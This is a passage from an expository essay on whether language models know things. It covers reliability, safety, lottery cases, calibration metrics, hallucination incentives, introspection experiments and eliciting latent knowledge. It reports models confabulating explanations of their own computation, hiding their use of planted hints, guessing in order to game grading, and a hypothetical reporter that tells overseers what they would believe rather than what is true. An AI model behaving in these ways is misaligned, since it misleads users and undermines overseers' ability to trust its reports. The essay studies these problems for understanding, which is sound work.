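| 90% | 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 | 89.5% |
| 50% | 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40 | 67.5% |
| 10% | 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.40 | 45.5% |

It would be strange if the model stopped knowing the date of Napoleon's death because more users asked about minor Swedish bishops. A narrower type, such as "answering questions about famous dates", is 95% reliable whatever else users ask. But we could also choose a type so narrow that it includes only this one answer. That type is 100% reliable if the answer is right, so every lucky guess would count as reliable.

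A reliabilist can reply that the right type is the mechanism that produced the belief. This standard is hard to apply to people, but researchers can look inside a model. Fierro and colleagues mention studies of how models recall facts and suggest that researchers may be able to distinguish recall from guessing. If the model recalls famous dates and guesses obscure ones, the two percentages describe two processes, and the belief about Napoleon comes from the more reliable one.

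Still, the mechanisms may not divide so neatly. A model may use the same mechanism for a date that appeared on a million pages of its training data as for one that appeared on ten, with weaker results as the number of pages falls. Someone then has to decide how many pages are enough to count as the same process, because nothing in the network determines that number.

### Sensitivity and safety

Other philosophers look at what the believer would have believed if things had been different. Nozick held that knowledge requires **sensitivity**, meaning that the believer would not hold the belief if it were false. A model's belief that Napoleon died on Saint Helena is sensitive, because if he had died on the ship taking him there, his companions would have written about it, historians would have repeated it, and a model trained on their books would believe that instead. An assistant's belief that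 a certain politician is still prime minister is not sensitive if it has no recent news, because it would believe the same thing if she had resigned last week.

Ernest Sosa gave the standard counterexample to the view that knowledge requires sensitivity. He drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his apartment building and seems to know that it will soon be in the basement. If the bag had snagged on the way down, he would still believe it was about to arrive, so his belief is not sensitive. An assistant that sends an email through a dependable server is in the same situation when it believes the message will arrive.

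Sosa and others proposed **safety** instead. A belief is safe if, formed in the same way, it could not easily have been false. Bags hardly ever catch in the chute, so Sosa's belief is safe. Safety also explains why many philosophers say that Henry lacks knowledge in a well-known case. He sees a barn and believes that it is one, not realising that all the other barns nearby are painted fronts for a film. His belief is true, but he could easily have been looking at a fake. An assistant would be like Henry if its search tool returned ten pages about a battle, nine of them fabricated, and it happened to open the accurate one.

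A model usually picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so researchers can test for something close to safety by asking it the same question a hundred times in several wordings. If it sometimes answers "Berlin" and sometimes "Hamburg", its correct answers could easily have been wrong. A stable answer can still be unsafe, because the world can change. For example, a model might name the same prime minister every time in the week before she resigns.

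A belief can also be safe without being knowledge. Duncan Pritchard imagined a man called Temp who reads the temperature from a broken thermometer. Its readings fluctuate randomly, but someone hidden in the room keeps adjusting the heating to match them. Temp could hardly be wrong, yet he does not learn the temperature from his thermometer. Similarly, if an assistant invented delivery dates and a clerk quietly rescheduled the deliveries to fit them, the assistant's statements would all be true, but only because of the clerk. Pritchard concluded that knowledge also requires the believer's success to be due to their own ability, which comes close to Zagzebski's view.

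### The losing lottery ticket

Claim D is that a certain ticket has lost a lottery whose winner has been drawn but not announced. The lottery has a million tickets and one winner, so the assistant should have a credence of 0.999999 in Claim D. Suppose the assistant also believes the claim outright, and the ticket has in fact lost. Most philosophers would say that the assistant still does not know that the ticket lost.

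One reason to doubt that people know a lottery ticket will lose is that, as Wright notes, someone who knew this could tear the ticket up. But if the prize is $500,000, the ticket is still worth 50 cents on average until the organisers announce the result, so an assistant that told the user to throw it away would be giving bad advice.

A newspaper that gets one report in a thousand wrong reports that a town has voted to build a bridge. The assistant, which had no idea how the vote would go, now has a credence of 0.999 that the town voted for the bridge. If the report is true, most people would say that the assistant knows about the bridge. Yet its risk of error was a thousand times greater than with the ticket. So a high enough credence cannot be what turns a true belief into knowledge, because any threshold low enough to include the belief about the bridge also includes the one about the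 ticket.

If the newspaper prints a winning number different from the user's, the assistant also knows that the ticket has lost and can tell the user so. Its credence that the ticket lost rises to about 0.999999999, because the ticket can now have won only if the newspaper made a mistake. But this increase cannot explain why the assistant now knows, because a credence of 0.999 was enough for it to know about the bridge.

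#### Why the newspaper might be better than the odds

Sensitivity gives the simplest explanation. If the ticket had won, an assistant that relied on the odds would still believe the ticket had lost. An assistant that relied on the newspaper would almost certainly have seen the winning number and dropped that belief. But sensitivity also rules out Sosa's knowledge about the rubbish.

**Safety** has more difficulty with the ticket. Some say the belief is unsafe because the ticket would have won with only a small change in how the numbered balls fell. But a misprint may also take only a small change, such as a slip of a finger. If we count how many similar situations would make each belief false, rather than how similar they are, the belief about the ticket is safer than the one based on the newspaper. A defender of safety therefore has to explain why a misprint is a more distant possibility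 than a winning ticket, and it is not obvious that it always is.

Evidence gives a claim what Martin Smith calls **normic support** if, given that evidence, it would take more explaining for the claim to be false than for it to be true. If the newspaper is wrong about the bridge, there must be an explanation, such as a careless reporter or a fraud. If the ticket has won, no special explanation is needed, because one of the tickets had to win. The rubbish chute example also fits this account, because something must have gone wrong if the bag never arrives.

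Normic support does less well with random errors. If the newspaper's printing machine changed a digit by chance in one report out of a thousand, a wrong report would need no more explanation than a winning lottery ticket, so readers could learn nothing from the newspaper, even though it would be as accurate as before. Language models raise the same problem because they choose words at random. A model that gives "1821" a probability of 0.999 will occasionally write another year by chance. Developers can avoid this by having the model always choose the most probable word, but it seems odd that doing so could turn a reader's true belief into knowledge.

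#### Denying that there is a difference

Some philosophers think the assistant does know that the ticket has lost, and that it merely sounds wrong to say so. One argument for this, which Wright also discusses, starts from other things people know. Suppose the assistant knows from the user's accounts that she will still need a mortgage next year. If she will, her ticket has not won the jackpot. It seems the assistant could deduce from this that the ticket has lost, and so know it without waiting for the newspaper.

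Someone who rejects that conclusion can deny that the assistant knew about the mortgage, or can agree with Nozick that a person may know one thing without knowing what obviously follows from it. Both positions are hard to accept. A third option is contextualism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* (2007) explains as the view that what "know" expresses depends partly on the situation of the person using the word.

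The opposing argument is that the assistant has the same evidence about every ticket. If it knows that this one lost, it also knows that the other 999,998 losers lost, and it has just as much reason to believe that the winner lost. Together, these beliefs imply the absurd result that no ticket won. But newspapers raise a similar problem. If a thousand independent reports each have a 0.999 chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.37. A reader who believes every report should therefore expect at least one to be wrong. So the problem with combining beliefs does not show that the odds are worse evidence than the newspaper.

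The better reason to keep the distinction is that it matters when someone has to act on a claim about an individual. In an example that L. Jonathan Cohen published in 1977, a thousand people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. The probability that a given spectator didn't pay is 0.501, which meets the usual civil court standard of "more likely than not". Most people think it would still be wrong to make him pay damages, and they would hardly change their minds if the share of gatecrashers were 99%. Similarly, an assistant that screens insurance claims could know that 99% of claims of a certain type are fraudulent and still have no evidence about a particular claimant beyond the type of claim she made.

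### Whether everything a model says is merely statistical

If odds alone do not give knowledge, there is a quick argument that models know nothing. A language model works with probabilities it learned from patterns in text, so everything it says is a guess from the odds. Krzanowski and Lipińska similarly describe what looks like knowledge in a model as the result of large-scale correlation.

How a system computes an answer is separate from what the answer depends on. Suppose 98% of forgotten Victorian novels are out of print, and a user asks a model whether one of them is still in print. The model's training data contains nothing about the book, so it answers that the book is out of print, as most are. This is a lottery belief, because the model would give the same answer about any other forgotten novel, including the few that are in print. By contrast, the model's answer that Napoleon died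 on Saint Helena depends on reports about Napoleon, and it gives different answers for emperors who died elsewhere.

Both answers come from the same kind of calculation. A person who has never calculated a probability can still guess from the odds, such as by assuming that a nurse is a woman. The newspaper's error rate is a statistic, but that does not make its report about the bridge a statistical guess.

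To find out which kind of answer a model has given, researchers can replace the novel's title with an invented one. If the model is just as sure that the invented novel is out of print, it probably based its answer on the type of book. Fierro and colleagues describe a similar experiment, in which researchers set aside facts that a model could predict without crucial parts of the question. A more demanding test is to change the reports and see whether the answer changes with them. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents that gave a false baking temperature, and its answer changed to match.

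Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, accepts that correct answers may lead us to attribute knowledge to chatbots but denies that they use this knowledge as a basis for their own conversational behaviour. He thinks more data and training will not change this. Yet the model with the false temperature also used that temperature when it wrote code for an oven, which is hard to explain if the information had no influence beyond questions about cakes. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, is more optimistic and argues that models can acquire tacit knowledge, a notion from the philosopher Martin Davies. Tacit knowledge concerns the causal structure behind a system's answers, so a list of correct answers is not enough to establish it. It is also weaker than the knowledge in dispute here, since people can have tacit knowledge of grammatical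 rules they could never state.

Many answers will combine recall with a guess from general patterns. A model may have seen one page about a minor French officer, and its training on thousands of others may shift its answer towards the years when such officers usually died. If it gives the right year, the page and the general pattern may both have contributed. Researchers could estimate how much each did by training another copy without the page, but doing this for every fact would be far too expensive. A user who reads "He died in 1832" cannot tell from the sentence whether the model recalled the officer's death or chose a likely year.

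## Whether a model can tell what it knows

A user who reads "He died in 1832" could ask the assistant whether it recalls the year of the officer's death or picked a likely one. To answer, the assistant needs to know something about itself as well as about the officer. Radford's contestant Albert gave the right date for Queen Elizabeth's death but thought he was guessing, so if he knew the date, he did not know that he knew it.

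Jaakko Hintikka argued in 1962 that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Williamson disagrees because he thinks knowledge needs a margin for error. Suppose a model has seen just enough text about the officer to give the right year reliably. With slightly less, it would have given a wrong year for some wordings of the question, with the same confidence. The model may know the year, but its belief that it knows is unsafe, since that belief could easily have been false.

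Honest speech depends mostly on this second kind of knowledge. An assistant has to choose between "He died in 1832", "I think he died in 1832" and "I don't know" before anyone checks the answer, so it has to rely on its own estimate of whether it is right. An assistant that estimates this well will rarely mislead anyone, even if it knows little, while a knowledgeable one that estimates it badly will state its guesses as flatly as its facts.

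### Measuring calibration

**Calibration** is the match between stated confidence and the share of claims that prove true. If an assistant is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. To measure this, researchers usually sort answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The **expected calibration error** is the average gap:

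ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc_b is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and conf_b is the average confidence in the bin. The **Brier score**, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, needs no bins:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − o_i)²

In this formula p_i is the confidence in answer i, and o_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both measures. Suppose an assistant gives ten answers, five of them with 90% confidence and five with 60%:

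| Confidence | Right answers | Gap | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 of 5 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 |
| 60% | 2 of 5 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40 |

The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15, and the Brier score is (0.85 + 1.40)/10 = 0.225.

A speaker can be perfectly calibrated and still know nothing of interest. Someone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads before every toss has a calibration error of zero in the long run, but never knows how the coin will land. Their Brier score is 0.25, while someone who looks at each coin before answering scores 0 on both measures.

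The same is true of rain in Oslo. In the invented figures from earlier, it rains during one hour in ten, so an assistant that has no weather report and always says 10% is perfectly calibrated. An assistant that reads the rain gauge and updates correctly is also perfectly calibrated. But the first has a Brier score of 0.09 and the second about 0.013, so the Brier score, unlike calibration, shows which one has learned something about the weather.

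A model can have a good Brier score without knowing that its predictions are true. An assistant that gives each of a million lottery tickets a 99.9999% chance of losing has perfect calibration and a Brier score of almost zero. But most philosophers would say that, before the winner is announced, the assistant does not know that any particular ticket has lost.

### What earlier models could estimate

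*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) reported one of the first tests on language models. It examined three models, including GPT-2, and found that the probabilities they gave their answers were a poor guide to whether the answers were right.

Two years later, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported much better results with models of up to 52 billion weights. The largest models were well calibrated on questions with lettered options, and a few example questions improved their calibration further. But calibration became much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", because the models tended to avoid that option.

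The researchers also had models answer open questions and then judge whether their own answers were true. Without examples, the models' estimates were poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Giving the models examples of the task improved the estimates, as did giving them several of their own answers side by side on short questions. The answers the largest model then rated as probably true were right far more often than its answers overall.

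In a third test, a model had to predict whether it could answer a question before proposing any answer. For each trivia question, the researchers generated 30 answers and trained the model to predict the share that would be right. They then measured how often the model gave a higher prediction to a question it could answer than to one it could not. Random guessing would score 0.5. The largest model scored 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on finishing stories. After it was also trained on other tasks, including finishing stories, it scored 0.85 on the stories.

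A model could predict its own success by learning which questions are hard for everyone, which would not be self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues therefore compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each predicted its own success slightly better than the other's.

Training a model to be an assistant can worsen its calibration. Reinforcement learning favours answers that score well, which tends to push the model's probabilities towards 0 or 1. Kadavath and colleagues found that their assistant models appeared badly miscalibrated, but that a single adjustment making all the probabilities less extreme largely fixed this on three tests. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

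These results are too old to show how well calibrated the assistants of 2026 are. Any single figure may also depend on whether researchers measure the model's internal probabilities or the ones it states in words, as consistency did for Qwen3.8-27B. Users normally see only the stated ones.

Reasoning before answering helps models recall stored facts, so a model that estimates whether it can answer before it has reasoned may say it doesn't know something it could recall a moment later. But a model may also invent facts as it reasons, so it should estimate again afterwards and not become more confident just because it has reasoned.

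### When a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

Anthropic looked for the mechanism behind these estimates in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. The researchers found a circuit, or group of connected parts of the network, that is active by default and makes the model reply that it lacks enough information. A name the model knows well, such as Michael Jordan, the basketball player, activates other features that suppress this circuit, so the model answers. The made-up name Michael Batkin does not activate those features, so the model declines to answer.

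The researchers tested whether these features control the response by changing them directly. When they activated the "known answer" features during a question about Michael Batkin, the model consistently claimed that he plays chess.

The mechanism can also misfire without any interference. If the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, familiarity may still suppress the default reply, and the model then invents an answer. The same may happen with a famous person if the question is obscure. The model can say where Napoleon died, but it may invent an answer when someone asks what he ate on a particular Tuesday in 1817.

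Familiarity misleads people in a similar way. Psychologists have found that people judge whether they will remember something partly by how familiar it seems, without checking whether the memory is there. This often works, because someone who recognises a name usually knows something about the person. But a signal that responds to the name cannot by itself show whether the model has the particular fact a user wants. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so other parts of the network may make finer distinctions.

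### Why models guess

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers attribute such answers to how developers first train models and how they later grade them.

#### Facts that appear once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can reliably get a person's birthday right only if some text states it. Suppose 20% of the statements about birthdays in a sample of text concern people whose birthday appears there only once. A statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing then predicts that about 20% of further statements would concern people whose birthdays are not in the sample. A model that imitates the text will also invent birthdays for such people.

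Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for a model that has learned to predict text but has had no further training. With a probability of at least 99%, its error rate is no lower than

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and N is the number of examples. With s = 0.2 and a billion examples, the error rate must be at least about 0.19 − δ. With a million examples, this lower bound falls to about 0.08 − δ. The result extends one from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). It assumes that the training text contains no mistakes, so the errors can't be blamed on false statements in that text.

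The last term, δ, measures a different kind of miscalibration from the one defined above. It compares the total probability the model gives to its likelier texts with how often those texts occur in the training distribution. It does not measure the confidence that the model states in words. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would imitate the training text badly and have a large δ.

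Errors are therefore a consequence of imitating text well, and later training could remove them. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never state a falsehood. A 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues concludes that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs, but as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) explains, it counts any mismatch between a model's output and the correct output as a hallucination. By that definition, "I don't know" is presumably a hallucination whenever an answer exists. So the proof shows that no model can answer everything correctly, but it doesn't show that a model has to make things up.

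#### Grading that rewards guessing

Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a model with a 1% chance of being right gains 0.01 points on average by guessing, so it scores best by always guessing. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

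They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

Answering has a positive average score only if p is greater than the threshold t. A mistake loses 3 points when t = 0.75 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points when t = 0.9. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average when t = 0.75, but 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 when t = 0.9, so in the second case the model should say that it doesn't know.

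The rule helps only a model that can estimate p. If a model is 95% confident in answers that are right 80% of the time, it will give them at the 90% threshold and lose an average of one point per answer. The rule also rewards a model for giving answers that are probably right, even if it doesn't know that they are. At a 75% threshold, an assistant without a weather report should answer that it is not raining in Oslo, since it is dry there nine hours in ten. At almost any threshold, it should say that the lottery ticket has lost.

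Arithmetic shows that guessing is the best strategy under ordinary grading. The claim that assistants keep guessing because developers pursue test scores is an argument from incentives, and an experiment with different grading could test it. Other causes may contribute. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* also mentions that human raters prefer responses that agree with them, which creates an incentive for assistants to confirm a user's mistake even when no test is involved.

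### How a model added 36 and 59

Claim E is "I added 36 and 59 by carrying the one." Anthropic traced the addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other computed its last digit. If the first path puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, and the second gives a last digit of 5, the sum must be 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described carrying the one.

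So E is false for this model, and the model cannot know something false. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to add separately from learning to explain addition. Its explanations imitate people who wrote about sums on paper, but it developed its method of adding during training, with no description to copy. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people also make up explanations for their own behaviour.

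Writing out the steps first only partly solves the problem. An assistant that adds numbers column by column in its answer can truthfully say that its written working carried a one, but those steps may not be what produced the result. When Anthropic asked a Claude model for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes experiments in which models used hints planted in a question but acknowledged them in their written reasoning less than half the time.

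Freedman and Toni ran each model they studied with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning improved self-reports in most of them. With reasoning, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B more often named the attribute that best explained their choices on all three subjects. On public policies, GPT-5-nano named it 55% of the time without reasoning and 75% with it. Ministral-3-14B named it less often with reasoning on all three subjects, but the researchers had to use two differently trained versions of that model, and the reasoning version's choices were harder to predict.

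### Looking for introspection

A true explanation of the addition would not be enough to show that a model can observe its own workings. A newer model might describe the two paths correctly because it had read Anthropic's post. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions that rule out such cases:

- The report must be accurate.
- It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
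- That influence must be internal, so the model cannot simply read its own earlier output and draw conclusions.
- The model must represent the state as a state of its own before it reports it. An urge to write "love" that comes out as "I am thinking about love" does not count.

A model that had read about the two paths would meet the first condition but not the second. Lindsey admits his experiments give only indirect evidence about the fourth condition.

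Some studies test whether a model can predict more about itself than an outsider can. In 2025, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in imagined situations, and each did so better than another model trained on records of the same behaviour. Song and colleagues, also in 2025, found no such advantage when models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* therefore calls the evidence mixed on whether models have privileged access to their own states.

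#### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's method changes the model's internal state and then checks whether the model's report of that state changes too. To find a pattern of activations for a concept such as bread, he recorded the model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He told the model that he might inject a thought into its network, added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial succeeded only if the model said it noticed an injected thought before it mentioned the word, and then named the right concept.

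At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. To test whether the injection just made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same patterns during unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. But when he injected concepts without explaining the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed. Lindsey warns that the details models add, such as what a thought feels like, may be invented.

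Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. At the most favourable layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of the trials with a usable answer, and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither model reported one in the trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials, and Llama in at most 12.9%. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected.

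Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. Their other control questions gave less reassuring results than Lindsey's. During injections at one setting, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than this at the same setting, but these results show that injections can make a model agree with absurd claims.

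*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how models detect injections. Some features respond to the disturbance and suppress others that would make the model answer no. This resembles the circuit that familiar names switch off, since in both cases the model gives a negative answer unless something suppresses it. The ability comes from later training. Before it, Gemma3-27B reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and in about 40% of trials with one. In another model, the ability first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

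#### Noticing a state or noticing something odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that these experiments leave a simpler explanation open. A model could pass Lindsey's trials by detecting only that something unusual was happening, because this was true exactly when its activations had been altered. To separate the two, they added trials in which the text alone pushed the model towards a concept, without any change to its activations. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when explicitly instructed to distinguish the two cases.

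Singh and colleagues also doubt that better accuracy would settle the question. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number in the network exceeded a limit. Such a rule might detect every injection without representing anything as a state of the model. This is the same problem as with the rain gauge, and it concerns Lindsey's fourth condition, which nobody has directly tested.

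A weaker ability might be enough for honest speech. An assistant that could detect that it had produced an answer in an unusual way would have a reason to express doubt, whether or not philosophers would call this introspection. The injection experiments suggest that some models have a crude receptor, in Shapere's sense, for disturbances in their own activations. It misses most disturbances and usually cannot identify the ones it detects. The experiments give no evidence that a model can observe how it adds two numbers.

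### Whether an answer came from the context or from stored information

An assistant that says it is raining in Oslo should be able to tell whether it has read a weather report or is relying on what it learned about Norway. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, showed that a model's activations contain this information. They tested whether three small models could name a person or place without seeing a Wikipedia passage about it. If a model could, they removed the name from the passage so that the model had to recall it; otherwise, they left the name in for the model to read.

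A probe trained on the models' activations then identified the source of an answer with a score of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording carried some information about the source, but much less than the activations did. Using the wrong source raised the models' error rates by up to 70%.

But a model may be unable to use the information that researchers can read with a probe. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested this in 2026 by giving models false statements, such as that the capital of France is Rome. The models had to predict from examples which of three categories described how strongly their own activations favoured the stored answer or the false one. On two versions of the task, Llama 3-70B was right 46% and 54% of the time. Singh and colleagues then trained a classifier that was given only the two names, "France" and "Rome",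 and it was right 50% and 55% of the time, so the model's accuracy is no evidence that it examined its own activations.

Lindsey's results are somewhat more favourable. Models could often name a concept he had injected into their activations while they read an unrelated sentence, and could still copy the sentence correctly, so they did not confuse the two. In another test, he inserted the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's previous reply, where it made no sense, and the model said the word was an accident. When he also injected the pattern for bread into its activations before that point, the model accepted the word as its own. This suggests that the model used its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant to write the word, though the injection made that judgment wrong.

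An assistant can often tell where an answer came from without introspection. If its context contains a two-minute-old report of rain in Oslo, it can quote the report. If nobody has mentioned Napoleon in the conversation, it can infer that it learned the date of his death in training. The source is harder to identify when the context and training agree. Suppose a user uploads a travel brochure that says Napoleon died on Saint Helena in 1821, then asks when he died. The assistant can truthfully say that the brochure gives 1821, but it may be wrong if it says it got the date from the brochure, because it would have given the same answer without it.

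## Claims that nobody can check

Calibration and Brier scores compare a model's answers with the right ones, so researchers can compute them only when somebody knows the right answers. Models also make claims about questions whose answers nobody knows. What could support such a claim depends on why the answer is unknown.

Some claims cannot be checked yet. If an assistant gives a 70% chance of rain in Oslo next Friday, anyone can score that forecast on Saturday, and claim D, about the lottery ticket, can be checked once the organisers announce the winner. Other claims take a lot of work to check. A historian might need weeks in an archive to establish when a minor Swedish bishop died, and checking claim E, about carrying the one, took a research team with special tools. Some claims can never be checked. Nobody can find out how the coin landed before someone spent it, or what Napoleon thought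 about as he fell asleep on a certain night in 1817, if he never told anyone.

Physicists check claims about particles they cannot see, so a claim about something unobservable can still be checkable. Some claims are hard to check because people disagree about what would make them true. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives the examples "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices". More evidence about France's borders would not settle the first.

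### The guarded diamond

A model may have information about something that its users cannot check. Getting the model to report that information is the problem of **eliciting latent knowledge**. Christiano, Cotra and Xu illustrate it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) with an imagined AI system that operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. The system includes a predictor, which takes a planned series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted video, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good to them.

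Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow. In one of them, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somehow, but the people watching see only a safe diamond. Installing more cameras may not help, because a system good enough at finding plans might find one that fools those too.

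A natural solution is to add a reporter, a second part of the network that uses the predictor's computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers would train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The **direct translator** translates the predictor's representations into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's location and reports whether it is inside the vault. The **human simulator** reports what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions.

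| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | "In place" | "In place" |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | "Gone" | "In place" |

People can supply correct answers only for situations like the first two, where the reporters agree, so training does not distinguish between the reporters. Christiano and colleagues say only that they have no argument that training wouldn't produce the human simulator. If these people sometimes make mistakes in their answers, training favours the human simulator, which copies the mistakes.

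Assistants face the same ambiguity when raters score their answers. If the raters cannot check an answer, an assistant may score at least as well by stating what they would conclude as by stating what its own information supports. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid this by training a model under a range of evaluators, from weak to strong, and then having it answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging. But no ideal evaluator took part in the training, so the model has to extrapolate, and it might answer as if the judge were a very careful human who is still relying on misleading evidence.

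### Looking for truth without labels

Since people cannot label the hard cases, another approach is to do without labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for truth inside a model by relying on the fact that a claim and its negation cannot both be true. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They recorded the model's activations for both versions, then subtracted the average for each answer to remove the difference caused by the words "Yes" and "No" themselves.

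They then trained a probe to turn the activations into two probabilities, p₊ that "Yes" is correct and p₋ that "No" is. Training minimised the average of

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises a lack of confidence. Neither term depends on whether the statement is true. A probe that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and one that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

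Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for favouring one option, and probes trained with labels were right 83.7% of the time. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the text with incorrectly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe on the same model stayed above 80%. The probe seemed to have found information that the model represented but that did not appear in its answers.

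Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a low loss is no evidence of this. A probe can track any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Suppose the probe gives p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 if it does, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible, even though the probe detects only whether the number of letters is odd or even.

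The proof doesn't show what a probe will find in practice, so the researchers ran experiments. They asked a model whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each question. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes perfectly separated the questions ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In a more realistic version, the text included a randomly chosen opinion from an expert called Alice, and the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion. This result is more worrying, because a probe that detects a person's opinion would behave like the human simulator.

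Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the method with simple factual sentences and their negations. The probes' accuracy was between 50% and 57%. The lowest possible score is 50%, because researchers may swap a probe's two groups if that improves the result. Most of the probes were detecting whether a sentence contained a negation. Stricter tests of coherence would help little, because properties other than truth can also pass them.

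Labels do not fully solve the problem either. Anyone who labels a sentence has to verify it first, so a probe that detects true, verifiable sentences would classify every labeled sentence correctly. It would fail only on true sentences that nobody can verify, which are the ones people most need it for.

### Whether truth probes carry over

Researchers can still test how well a probe trained on one kind of claim works on another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined earlier probes that were trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish-to-English translations. The probes were right 97% of the time, compared with 49% for a classifier that used only the wording. But when a probe was trained only on "larger than" sentences, its accuracy on "smaller than" sentences was 7% in one model and 55% in another, so in the first model it got nearly everything backwards.

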